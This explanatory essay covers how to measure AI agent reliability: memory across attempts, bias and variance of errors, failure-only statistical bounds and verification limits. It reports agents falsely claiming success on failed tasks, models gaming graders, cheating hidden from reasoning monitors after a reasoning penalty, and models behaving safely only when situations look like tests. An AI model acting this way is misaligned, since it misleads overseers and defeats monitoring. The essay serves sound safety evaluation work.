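The formulas for pass^k and pass@k assume that attempts are independent. Agents that remember earlier attempts break this assumption, and *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured by how much. Its 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm each contain a hidden trap, such as a lock that opens only anticlockwise or a transparent lid over the box where the robot must put some cubes. Each task came in three versions, and the agent had up to three attempts at each.

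OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and on 86.7% within three. Memory of earlier attempts contributed to this gain, although three independent attempts at 50% would give almost the same total by luck (1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%). The effect of memory is clear from a comparison on the 34 tasks where the scene resets after a failure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts at these tasks. When a fresh copy without any memory made each retry, the total rose only to 62%, compared with the 83% expected from independent attempts, because the copies kept trying the same first idea and falling into the same trap. When the agent kept its memory, the total reached 86%.

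Most of the successful first attempts also included mistakes. In 43.3% of all cases, the agent made a mistake and fixed it before the attempt ended, and in 6.7% it made no mistakes.

An agent's own reports are an unreliable way to count its failures. On two of the tasks with subtle traps, agents claimed success in 85% of the attempts they had failed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gripper had stopped early, but it mistook the box's transparent lid for its floor and let go. It then reported that it had verified the cubes' position. Prompting it to verify every goal condition raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, while telling it about the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%.

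The harness also affects an agent's success. With GPT-6.1-Sol, extra instructions about testing assumptions and rechecking finished steps raised success within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0%. A test result therefore applies to the model and its harness together, and the agent needs a new test if either changes.

### Consistent error and varying error

Repeated runs also help with an older question in this field, whether an agent fails because it is pursuing a wrong goal or because it is erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

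error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, and the variance is the spread of its behaviour around that average. The error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The two agents with 90% average success also illustrate this. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the right answer is always 1. A task with success rate ρ then has a squared bias of (1 − ρ)² and a variance of ρ(1 − ρ), which add up to 1 − ρ. For the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, this is 0.01 + 0.09, so 90% of its error is variance. For the agent that always fails on the same tasks, all of the error is bias.

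Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions explain part of this, since they take more reasoning. But even among answers to the same question, long ones varied more than short ones, although both were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the data for the hardest questions were noisy.

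A model that steadily pursued one wrong goal should make the same kind of error each time. Hägele and colleagues expect future agents to fail on difficult tasks in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion needs qualification because the measure covers outcomes, and an agent can pursue a fixed goal with varying success. If an agent always tried to trick its tests but succeeded only half the time, much of its error would count as variance. Consistent error does not prove that an agent has the wrong goal either. KataGo repeatedly misjudged encircled groups while still playing to win.

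The choice of tasks also matters, because these tasks had clear right answers and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched what the designers wanted. They worry that a wrong objective would cause most of the error in more capable models, since these get closer to whatever their training rewards.

Averaging several answers reduces the error that varies between them but not the error they share. With o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and did not change the bias. Averaging cannot correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

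### Agents that game their graders

An agent trained on a wrong reward may consistently game it, satisfying the grader without doing the task. Developers still find this in their newest models. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google reports that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to.

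Unlike the Turtlebot, language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that plans to cheat often writes down the plan. Training can make this reasoning less reliable as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reasoning itself affected the reward. According to Dragan and Popa, this happened by accident, because a penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote about them.

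Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheating solutions also grew by 26%, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model went on mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause of the change. This was a single small run and not part of a released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

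IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers deliberately built loopholes into four training environments. Models learned to exploit them, and more capable models did so more often, even while they became better at the real task. In one experiment, harmful and harmless requests came in different styles, and the models learned to behave safely in situations that looked like a test and unsafely in others. The results can't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers planted the loopholes. But they point to a serious problem for anyone who measures failure rates, because a model that behaves safely only when a situation looks like a test will pass the test and still behave unsafely in use.

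### Sampling carries over, but proofs mostly do not

The Clopper–Pearson bound needs only a count of failures, so it applies to a language model as well as to a small robot. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) mention researchers who draw whole conversations at random from a stated distribution and use the results to bound the chance of a catastrophic reply.

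The tester has to draw new tasks, not just repeat old ones. If an agent always fails on one task in ten and never on the others, it has a 35% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure when those episodes are thirty attempts at each of ten randomly chosen tasks. That is the chance that none of the ten is a task it fails on. The grader must also be right, and almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks contain errors. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, nearly all agents looked better at judging their own success, because a wrong answer key makes justified confidence look like overconfidence.

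Proving that an agent behaves correctly over a range of inputs is especially hard when the agent is built on a language model. Verifiers already have difficulty with large image classifiers, and language models are far bigger. Their inputs are also hard to enclose in a range. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests of 20 tokens, and changing one word can reverse a request's meaning, so there is no equivalent of a range such as "every distance within two centimetres".

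Attention layers, which let a language model relate distant words to each other, are also hard to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y can each be anything from −1 to 1, even the tightest linear bounds on the product xy allow every value from −1 to 1 when x and y are both 0, although the true product is 0. Splitting the range into smaller regions removes this kind of error for a ReLU unit but not for a product, which remains curved in every region. Verifiers can still bound the outputs of small networks with attention, but the errors grow from layer to layer.

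Even a perfect verifier would need a specification. Engineers could write one for the Turtlebot, but nobody can list every reply that would mislead a customer. Desktop agents improved after researchers spelled out the success criteria, which shows how much is missing from an ordinary request.

Engineers can write narrower rules about commands and enforce them with a shield. For example, a program can block any refund larger than the original payment, whatever the agent's reasoning, and an engineer can check that program by conventional methods. This shield would stop some of the wrong refunds that were common in τ-bench, but it could not check whether the customer had asked for a refund at all.

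### Forty failures and two very different limits

Developers also test whether an agent can do things they hope it can't, such as acquiring resources for itself. Complete successes may be too rare to measure directly, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and have the agent attempt each one from a prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how much evaluators can conclude from a record of only failures, which they call a clean sheet, about an agent that may try many times.

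Their example comes from a 2024 evaluation of two early Gemini models. One task had four milestones, and each model failed all ten unassisted attempts at each milestone, giving 40 failures per model. Suppose the developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The first step is to find the success rates that 40 failures cannot rule out. If every milestone has the same success probability p, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.088. Equal probabilities are the least favourable case for both limits below.

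What happens next depends on what a failure costs the agent. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass four milestones in a row. Such a run has probability p⁴, or about 0.00006, and within B attempts it can end at B − 3 different points. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

(B − 3) · p⁴,

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (An attempt here means one try at one milestone. A more exact calculation by computer extends the limit to 185.)

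If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. The chance of that is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same 40 failures support a limit of only 10 attempts. Tasks with occasional save points fall between these two cases.

Whether a failed attempt erases progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 failed trials if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if progress survives. They therefore need to find out what a failed attempt erases before deciding how many trials to run.

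Both limits assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the prepared situation. The trials do not test this assumption, and it can fail when success at different milestones has a shared cause. Suppose an agent passes every milestone if it has a certain piece of knowledge and fails them all without it. If the chance that it has the knowledge is 8.8%, its chance of passing two milestones in two attempts is also 8.8%, not 0.088², or 0.8%. The agent might also find a route that skips a milestone.

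The assumption is also violated when agents learn from failure, as agents with memory do and as GPT-6 Astra did on the robot tasks. If an agent will keep its notes between attempts in real use, evaluators should at least include trials in which it starts with notes from earlier failures.
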